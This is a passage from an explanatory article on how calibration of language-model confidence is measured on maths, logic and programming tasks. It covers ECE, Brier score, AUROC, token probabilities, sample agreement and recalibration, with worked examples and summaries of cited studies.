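# Confidence and correctness in language models on formal reasoning tasks

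## What calibration means when answers can be checked

Large language models make mistakes when they do arithmetic, solve competition problems, write code and prove theorems, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Researchers therefore look for signs of how likely a particular answer is to be correct, either in the text or in the numbers the model computes while producing it. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 meant to give that probability. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence.

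Mathematics, logic and programming suit this research because a fixed rule determines whether an answer is right. But the correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on chance, so an 80% probability of having got it right needs careful definition.

### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. It can always pick the most probable token, but more often it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can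 get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This helps because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. To compute 347 × 28, for example, a model can write that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, and then needs only to add the two.

Models first learn to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers then often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several traces and answers for one problem, an automatic check marks each answer, and the training algorithm makes the texts with correct answers more probable and the others less so. In its basic form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the model was, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

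### Tasks with a fixed answer

In a formal task, fixed rules determine whether an answer is right or wrong. In arithmetic, the only correct answer to 347 × 28 is 9,716. A competition problem might ask for the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026, which are 49 because 7 to the fourth power ends in 01 and the pattern repeats every four steps. A typical logic puzzle is set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If an islander, A, says of himself and his companion B, "We are both knaves", then A must be a knave and B a knight. A programming task may ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, which is then tested on lists for which the correct result is known. In machine-checked proof, the model might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, writing the proof in the language of a proof assistant. This is a program that accepts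 the proof only if every step follows.

These checks differ in strength. Faulty reasoning can end in the right number, and a program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input. When researchers report that an answer was correct, they mean that it passed the check they used.

### What the probability refers to

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. The output might depend on a coin toss we did not see, in which case we can find it out only by looking at the coin. Or the program might compute something we have not worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, in which case we can find the answer by thinking for long enough.

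Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about a digit of π, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any true statement about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. No actual reasoner, human or machine, can do this. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) therefore uses probability to describe how uncertain one might be about a statement whose truth nobody has yet calculated, rather than to describe a random variable.

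Confidence in a mathematical answer can be checked against a record of many similar cases. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if there is no quick way to guess the digits of π, a good reasoner should give about 10% probability to the claim that some far-off digit is a 7, since about one such claim in ten is true. They list calibration as one requirement for reasoning about logic in limited time. An 80% confidence in the answer to a sum is therefore a prediction that 80% of the answers in a class of similar cases are right, even though the sum itself always comes out the same.

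Calibration is a property of sets of answers. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction is either right or wrong, so any confidence other than 0 or 1 differs from the outcome, while ten predictions at 70% are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. Two calibrated scores can therefore differ for the same answer. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of two calibrated weather forecasts that put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30%. Both can be calibrated because each averages over a different set of days. Similarly, a score based on a question's topic and a score based on the whole reasoning trace could both be calibrated and still differ for a particular answer.

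Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor's errors may come from real randomness or from a fixed pattern too complex for the predictor to follow, and that the size of the errors isn't enough to tell which. Formal tasks differ from the weather because only the second cause is possible once a model has written its answer. A perfect checker would give every answer a confidence of 0 or 1, so any value in between reflects a limit of the method that produced it.

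Before a model writes its answer, whether that answer will be right also depends on chance, because the model samples tokens at random. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a given answer is right from how often the model would solve the question over many tries. If a model solves a question on seven runs in ten, a confidence of 0.7 matches the solve rate exactly, so its squared error against that rate is zero. Its squared error against single answers, each scored 1 or 0, averages 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that the difference between these two errors is always the variance of correctness across runs, here 0.7 × 0.3.

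A signal can be excellent for deciding whether to accept the answer at hand but poor for deciding whether more attempts are worth making. Yang and colleagues tried to predict, for each of 500 competition problems, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts by the open model Qwen3-8B would succeed. Knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right gave a mean squared error of 0.154, while knowing the solve rate gave 0.0005. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gave 0.013. Most published work concerns the answer at hand.

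### Five signals

Researchers read confidence from five main places:

- Token probability: the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, in the final answer or across the whole trace.
- Agreement between samples: the share of repeated runs that end in the same answer.
- Stated confidence: a percentage or phrase the model writes to say how sure it is.
- Hedges: words of doubt in the text, such as "maybe" or "not sure".
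- Answer commitment: the point in the trace after which the model's answer no longer changes.

None of these five is itself a probability of being correct. A token probability is the probability of a piece of text, and a count of hedges is not a probability. Some measures of quality need only a ranking of answers from less to more sure, which any of the five can provide. Others need a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the answer is correct.

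### The measures

The most common measure of calibration came into wide use through work on image classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, asked whether, out of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 were right. A test set seldom holds many predictions at exactly the same value, so they sorted predictions into bins, for example from 0.8 to 0.9, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

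ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Guo and colleagues took this binned calibration measure from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) traces the underlying idea to Foster and Vohra in 1997. The 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues became influential because it found that, on a standard set of images, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggested that this happens because once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. By Lane's count, researchers have since proposed about ten new calibration metrics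 a year, and his review covers 82.

The Brier score is the average, over individual answers, of the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower is better, and only giving the true probability minimizes the expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, and the worked example below shows the practical effect.

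Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Unlike calibration, it doesn't depend on the score's scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

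### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It gives 60% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of those are right. In all, 69 answers are right and 31 are wrong.

The answers given with 60% confidence are calibrated, since 24 of the 40 are correct. Those given with 90% confidence are correct only 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. They make up 0.6 of all answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

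For the Brier score, the 90% answers contribute 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.6, and the 60% answers contribute 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6. Dividing the sum by the 100 answers gives 0.222.

There are 69 × 31 = 2,139 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of these pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,249.5 / 2,139, or about 0.58, so the model's confidence ranks its answers only a little better than chance, which would give 0.5.

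Now change the numbers and leave the answers alone.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60 answers, 60% to 40 (original) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% to all 100 answers | 0 | 0.214 | 0.5 |
| 75% to the 60 answers, 60% to the 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

Giving every answer 69% brings ECE to zero, because 69% of the answers are right. But the confidence then gives no information about any particular answer, and AUROC falls to 0.5. Gopalan and Hu point out more generally that a predictor that always outputs the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises ECE, or any other calibration measure in use before theirs, whatever the outcomes. The original predictions here average 78%, and giving that to every answer would leave ECE at exactly 0.09 while removing the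 ranking. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

The Brier score also improves, even though the flat 69% discards information. Its baseline of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139 depends only on how often the model is right. The original numbers add a penalty of 0.0135 for miscalibration (0.6 × 0.15²) and subtract 0.0054 for separating a better group of answers from a worse one. The flat 69% removes both terms, and because the penalty was larger, the score falls, which is an improvement. A better Brier score can thus accompany a worse ranking, which is a good reason to report AUROC beside it.

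Lowering 90% to 75% removes the penalty and keeps the credit, so this version has the best Brier score of the three. AUROC stays at 0.58 because the order of the answers has not changed. Researchers call this adjustment recalibration. Guo and colleagues describe this form of it, histogram binning, which gives each bin its observed accuracy. They fit it on a separate set of answers because a correction will look good on the answers used to fit it. Recalibration takes little compute and corrects the scale, but it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the original signal did.

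A confidence score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it were 60% for every right answer and 40% for every wrong one, AUROC would be a perfect 1 but ECE would be 0.40. Real methods also tend to do better on one measure than the other. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 reasoning traces from six models, using questions from medicine, finance, law and mathematics. The best AUROC was 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, and they came from different families of methods.

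### When the model may decline to answer

Confidence is often useful because it lets someone withhold doubtful answers. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model in the example answers only where it has 90% confidence, coverage drops from 100% to 60% and selective risk from 31% to 25%. If it instead reported 69% confidence on every question, any threshold would let through all the answers or none.

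Rejecting some cases to reduce errors on the rest is an old idea in machine learning. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set an acceptable error rate and had an image classifier reject as many cases as necessary to meet it. On the large ImageNet collection, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label was missing from the classifier's top five for only 2% of the images it accepted, but about 40% of the images were left unclassified.

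How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a payoff with a threshold τ: a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns nothing. The expected payoff from answering is therefore positive only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. With τ at 0.8, the original model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, but only 75% of them are right, so its average payoff is −0.03 per question. The recalibrated model assigns those answers 75% confidence, declines to give them, and averages zero. Both models have the same AUROC because it measures only how well confidence ranks answers, which determines which ones to drop first, while knowing when to stop dropping them requires calibration.

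Models that decline some questions are also hard to compare with models that always answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that plain accuracy counts a declined question as a wrong answer, while the rate of false answers counts it as a right one. In the example, declining the 40 less confident questions would make the model look much worse on accuracy, which would fall from 69% to 45%, but much better on false answers, which would fall from 31% to 15%. Accuracy on the answered questions alone, 75%, hides how many went unanswered. The paper proposes comparing risk at equal coverage, or comparing the whole curve of risk against coverage.

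### Where measurement goes wrong

ECE can change greatly with the choice of bins, as Gopalan and Hu show with a two-question example. A model always gets one question right, with confidence just above 50%, and always gets the other wrong, with confidence just below 50%. If both fall in the same bin, average confidence and accuracy are each 50%, so ECE is zero. If a bin boundary at 50% separates them, ECE is nearly 0.5. With bins of equal width, ECE is therefore zero when the number of bins is odd and nearly 0.5 when it is even.

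Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. When replies cluster like this, most bins of equal width are almost empty, and the expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. For the same set of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, ten bins of equal width gave an ECE of 0.082, while ten bins with equal numbers of answers gave 0.051. The study's absolute figures call for caution, because it reports 78% accuracy for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the leading models of early 2025 at about 95%. The difference between the two ECE values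 does not depend on those absolute figures, and it is as large as many of the improvements that calibration papers report.

No set of bins is perfect. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE with a finite-sample guarantee without assumptions about the data.

Small samples push ECE upwards. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 20 answers at 80%. By luck alone, the share of right answers in that bin will typically miss 80% by about seven points. ECE counts every miss as positive, so misses in different bins don't cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times with 200 examples and 15 bins, and ECE was consistently large even though the true error was zero. They found that the bias was worst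 for perfectly calibrated models. It also affected the choice of recalibration method. Across ten image classifiers, choosing by the usual ECE found the best method three times, while choosing by a less biased version found it seven times. They recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. Small samples are a particular problem in competition mathematics, since the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for models, has only 30 problems a year across its two papers.

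Answer keys contain mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues took parts of fifteen well-known benchmarks and rechecked by hand each question on which at least one leading model disagreed with the key. They report that 5% of GSM8K questions are flawed, but they count 27 flawed questions among the 300 they examined, which is 9%. Some had wrong solutions, but more were ambiguous or contradicted themselves, such as a problem that has ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. On most of the benchmarks, such flaws accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. A study of hedging words, discussed later, also encountered label errors.

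Errors in the answer key can seriously distort research on confidence. A model that is right 99% of the time, with 99% confidence, would score about 94% on a benchmark where 5% of the keys are wrong, so it would look overconfident by five points. About five in six of its recorded errors would be right answers marked wrong, so a study of its "confident errors" would mostly be a study of the benchmark's mistakes.

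Calibration scores are also hard to interpret on benchmarks where models are nearly always right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a model that is uniformly confident gets a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right on 98 questions out of 100 and gives 99% confidence every time has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of about 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its ECE and Brier score are much better than those in the worked example above, but they reflect easy questions. A fair reading of a Brier score compares it with the score for always giving the average accuracy as the confidence, which here is also about 0.02.

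Harder questions produce more errors to measure, but they don't show whether a model is less confident when it makes one of its rare mistakes on easy questions. Those mistakes are real, since Vendrow and colleagues found that for most tasks in their cleaned benchmarks, no model of January 2025 answered everything correctly. Measuring confidence on such mistakes takes very large test sets. With only two wrong answers in a hundred, AUROC depends entirely on how those two rank by confidence. It is 1 if both rank lowest, and 0.5 if one of them moves to the top.

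## The view that a model's own probabilities show how likely it is to be right

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a confidence score built from these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. The reason to trust them is how models are first trained. At each position in the training text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose a model can only give the same probability to every question in a group of true-or-false questions, 70% of which have the answer "true". Its average loss per question is 0.61 if it gives "true" a probability of 0.7, and 0.76 if it gives 0.9, so training pushes the probability towards 0.7.

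This argument is strongest when the whole answer is a single token. A worked solution runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and most of the research on this view concerns how to combine their probabilities into one confidence score.

### From multiple choice to P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions that the model answered with only a letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each option was right. Calibration improved with model size but got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses people prefer, looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing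 the models' scores by 2.5 before the softmax turns them into probabilities, largely corrected this on three tests.

Kadavath and colleagues extended the idea to open-ended answers by turning each answer into a true-or-false question. The model first answers the original question, then receives a new prompt containing that question, its answer labeled as a "proposed answer", and the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option (A), regardless of which option it would write.

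"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true, on arithmetic, GSM8K word problems and HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks with tests. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Without examples, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. The examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC, which measures how well P(True) ranks right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped on short answers, but less on full solutions and programs. Models of every size judged smaller models' answers more accurately than those of larger models.

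### Scores from the text itself

Other scores need no second question. Suppose a model writes n tokens, to which it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. At any one position, let q(v) be the probability it gave to each token v in its vocabulary. The common scores are:

- Answer-token average: the mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the working.
- Length-normalised sequence probability: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), over everything the model wrote.
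- Entropy: −Σ q(v) ln q(v) at each position, usually averaged over positions.
- Margin: the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up.
- P(True), in its normalised form: q(True) / (q(True) + q(False)), after the extra question.

The product of the probabilities shrinks with every token, so a long correct solution can score below a short wrong one. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, removes this penalty. Entropy and margin also reflect the tokens the model didn't choose. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 and the margin is 0.5. If they have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 and the margin is 0.97.

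Except for P(True), these scores reflect uncertainty about both wording and substance. For example, a model that gives "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities has high entropy at that position, even though the choice doesn't change the argument.

### Why answer tokens are nearly always confident

Looking only at the final answer would avoid most of the wording problem, but it creates a worse one because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning already written, even when that reasoning is wrong. For example, a straight 100-metre fence with a post every 10 metres, including both ends, has 11 posts. If a model writes "100 / 10 = 10, so the fence has 10 posts", it will then give "10" as its final answer with a probability close to 1, because text that starts this way rarely ends with another number. Any uncertainty arose earlier, when the model divided without adding one.

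Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They used four sets of questions, including mathematical problems about figures, to test models that read both images and text. In one case the correct length was 2 inches, but the model's probability for its eventual answer, 3 inches, rose sharply as the trace converged on it. When the models reasoned before answering, they got more of the mathematical questions right, but their answer-token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one prompted to. Longer traces had lower confidence on average, so length was not the cause.

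Text-only mathematics shows the same saturation. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, GSMHard (similar problems with much larger numbers) and SVAMP (short word problems). Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got 4.2% of GSM8K, 19.0% of GSMHard and 2.8% of SVAMP wrong. The ECE of its answer-token average equalled these error rates, at 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1.

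### Small differences across a whole solution

The working may still hold the doubt that the answer tokens have lost. Take a solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999. Its length-normalised probability is also 0.999. Now suppose that one token, where the model chose the wrong operation, had a probability of only 0.4. The score becomes

exp((199 × ln 0.999 + ln 0.4) / 200) ≈ 0.994

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution and gives every token a probability of 0.999 except one, which gets 0.4. The model was more likely than not to write that step differently, but the step lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities by only about half a percentage point. It lowers their product much more, from 0.82 to 0.33, but the product also shrinks with length, so a 1,000-token solution with no doubtful step would have a product of 0.37. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages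 only the lowest tenth of the token probabilities. In this example, the doubtful step lowers that average to 0.969, a drop ten times as large as the drop in a simple average over all tokens.

Ma and colleagues found small differences in average token probability between solutions that reached the right answer and those that didn't. The averages started out alike, because many solutions open with similar phrases, but as the text went on they tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Averaging over the whole solution gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.053 with the whole solution and 0.166 with the answer tokens.

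Some of this success is probably luck. With the same model and score, ECE was 0.457 on GSMHard, where accuracy was 35%, compared with 82% on GSM8K. A score that stayed near 0.8 regardless of difficulty would produce this pattern, because 0.8 is close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K and far above its accuracy on GSMHard. The length-normalised version, which responds more to single improbable tokens, did better on GSMHard but still had an ECE of 0.320. Ma and colleagues report calibration errors and Brier scores but not AUROC, so their figures don't show how well any of these scores rank answers.

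### Asking again, and disturbing the network

Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that need more computation. For P(True), the standard procedure processes the problem and solution a second time. Their version adds the verification question directly after the solution, so the program can reuse what it has already computed. This cut the extra token processing by 88% on average, and its ECE was equal to or lower than that of standard P(True) in 10 of the 15 combinations. The ECE of standard P(True) ranged from 0.020 to 0.634.

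The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps the written solution fixed and runs the network over it several times, each time switching off a random part of it. The score compares the resulting probabilities for the answer tokens:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the separate distributions

Ma and colleagues calculate confidence by subtracting the disagreement between runs from 1. Disagreement is the entropy of the runs' averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate runs. If every run puts nearly all its probability on "10", both entropies are close to zero and confidence is close to 1. If half the runs put nearly all their probability on "10" and the other half on "11", the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, while each separate run has an entropy near zero. Disagreement is then about 0.69 and confidence about 0.31.

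On GSMHard, dropout had the lowest ECE of the uncorrected scores for every model, between 0.028 and 0.188. But it needs about five runs, and the result depends heavily on the dropout rate, which is the share of the network switched off in each run. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 10% to 15% increased ECE from 0.159 to 0.510. Ma and colleagues chose the rate for each model and dataset using 100 problems with known answers. Since a higher rate generally lowers confidence, this choice is a form of recalibration, and comparing dropout with scores that were not tuned this way is biased in its favor.

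### Correcting the scale

If a score moves only between 0.994 and 0.999, a function fitted to problems with known answers can spread it over a wider range. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. It converts the score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), multiplies by a constant a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back to a probability. Temperature scaling is simpler and only divides the model's logits by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which might map 0.999 to 90% and 0.994 to 40%.

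Both kinds of correction greatly reduced ECE when Ma and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same dataset, and as few as 50 labelled problems were often enough for a large improvement. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSMHard, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the answer-token average from 0.725 to 0.027. But the model answered only 26% of the problems correctly, so assigning every answer a confidence of 26% would have given about as low an ECE.

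The fitted Platt curves show that some scores held little information. For P(True) with DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K, a was 0.054 and b was 0.46, so raising P(True) from 50% to 99% raises the corrected confidence only from about 61% to 67%. The correction still cut ECE from 0.315 to 0.016, because it moved nearly all the scores close to the model's measured accuracy of 65%. That accuracy is itself doubtful, because the researchers suspect that the model scored badly after learning to write its final answers in a different format from the one their program looked for. If so, some of the confident answers marked wrong were correct.

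A correction learned on one dataset can also worsen calibration on another. Ma and colleagues tested this by applying isotonic regression to the answer-token average. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209 because it reduced overconfidence there. A correction fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189 because it lowered the confidence assigned to answers that were mostly right. Transferring corrections between models was riskier still. The correction fitted for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

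### Agreement between samples

Repeated attempts at the same problem can also reveal a model's probabilities. Self-consistency, also known as majority voting, runs the model several times, extracts the final answers and takes the most common one. The share of runs that produced this answer is the confidence. If 7 of 10 runs on the fence problem end in 11, confidence is 0.7. This share estimates the total probability of every trace that ends in 11, a sum with too many terms to compute directly. Different wordings of the same argument count towards the same answer, so uncertainty about wording has little effect on the confidence.

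*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of measuring confidence from the agreement among a model's sampled answers: the share of the top answer, one minus the normalised entropy of the answers, and the gap between the top two shares. If the top answer has 50% of the samples, the first measure is the same whether one rival has 49% or nine rivals split the rest equally, but the gap is 1 point in the first case and about 44 in the second. With 40 samples per question on mathematics, planning and other reasoning tasks, all three measures usually had better (lower) Brier scores than the alternatives. LLaMA-70B scored 0.154 with the share of the top answer and 0.252 with token probabilities. Three to five samples were enough for a noticeable improvement. The models tested were of the GPT-4 generation or older.

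When answers are free text, counting them requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second model to group answers that imply each other and then computes the entropy over the groups. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this grouping adds nothing for numerical answers, because once 26 and 26.00 count as equal, the groups are the distinct answers. With five samples, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if they split four to one and 0.67 if they split three to two. On 50 GSM8K problems with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 for detecting errors. That estimate is rough, since GPT-4o, for example, got only about two problems wrong.

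*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the probability a model puts on its top answer to be calibrated. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, however worded, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the top answer in those cases would reduce the training loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such shift would help. It also assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. For the shift to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer.

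That condition is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem the model has yet to work through. In more than 650 tests, models that had only learned to predict text were well calibrated when they answered at once, even on mathematics. When they reasoned first, they became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was much lower than its accuracy. Models further trained on instructions and preferences were often overconfident. When they reasoned first, they were overconfident on competition-level problems but underconfident on GSM8K. The strongest theoretical argument for this view therefore doesn't cover the models that people now use for mathematics.

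Lyu and colleagues found that reasoning improves calibration in larger models. This appears to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures. Lyu and colleagues used the Brier score, which also rewards better accuracy and ranking, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration error alone. The studies also sampled at different temperatures, 0.4 and 1. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so runs agree more often, and near zero almost all of them give the same answer. An agreement of 80% therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature.

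### Weighting the votes

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 68% to 82%, but required 511 extra traces per problem and 100 million extra tokens. The paper's method, DeepConf, uses token probabilities to select which traces to count in the vote.

At each position it takes the k most probable tokens and computes

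token confidence = −(1/k) × (sum of the logarithms of their probabilities)

Token confidence is high when one token has most of the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69. DeepConf averages token confidence over windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens, so that averaging over a long trace doesn't hide a low-confidence passage. It then scores the trace by its lowest-confidence windows or by its last 2,048 tokens.

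With 512 traces per problem, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.0% on the 2025 examination with plain voting and 99.9% when only the tenth of traces with the most confident endings voted, a difference of about one problem out of 30. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the same filter lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to high confidence on wrong traces. The reduction in tokens is more convincing. Fu and colleagues stopped each trace as soon as confidence over a window of tokens fell below a threshold, and generated no more traces once the votes agreed. This cut the tokens GPT-OSS-120B used on the examination by 85%, with no loss of accuracy.

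A trace may score as confident simply because it is short. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) collected 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well DeepConf's lowest-window score separated right from wrong traces for the same problem. The score's AUROC was 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on GSM8K. Ranking the traces from shortest to longest did better on the competition problems, at 0.715, and about as well on GSM8K, at 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, what was left separated right from wrong traces no better than chance on either set of problems.

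Longer traces have lower minimum confidence partly because token confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer trace is more likely to include a low point. When Mallappa extended the text within single traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when she shuffled the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the values.

This evidence comes from one small model, and only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Larger models on harder problems may behave differently. But Fu and colleagues compared their filter mainly with plain majority voting, so its gains could have come from preferring shorter traces. Entropy patterns along a trace, discussed later, may hold information that a single low point does not.

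### Predicting agreement from one answer

Training a model to predict how much its answers would agree can also save computation. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained their models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The training used 30 attempts per question, each marked right or wrong. After the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on GSM8K. Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75.

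*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a way to calibrate a model's confidence without an answer key, using as few as two attempts per question. The model answers each question twice, and the method records whether the answers match. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, so the method estimates the average agreement across questions whose first answers had similar token-probability scores. For example, the second answer might match 70% of the time when the first scored around 0.97. Isotonic regression uses these averages to correct the scores. The method can also train a probe to predict a match, then correct the probe's output in the same way. After calibration, the model answers each new question only once.

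The researchers tested nine reasoning models on two sets of mathematical problems, and also tested six of the models on three sets of trivia and science questions.

| Score | Answers needed in use | ECE, mathematics | ECE, all tasks | Brier score, all tasks | AUROC, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 1 | 0.147 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Whole-sequence probability | 1 | 0.102 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
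| Whole-sequence probability, corrected | 1 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Probe, trained on two answers per question | 1 | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
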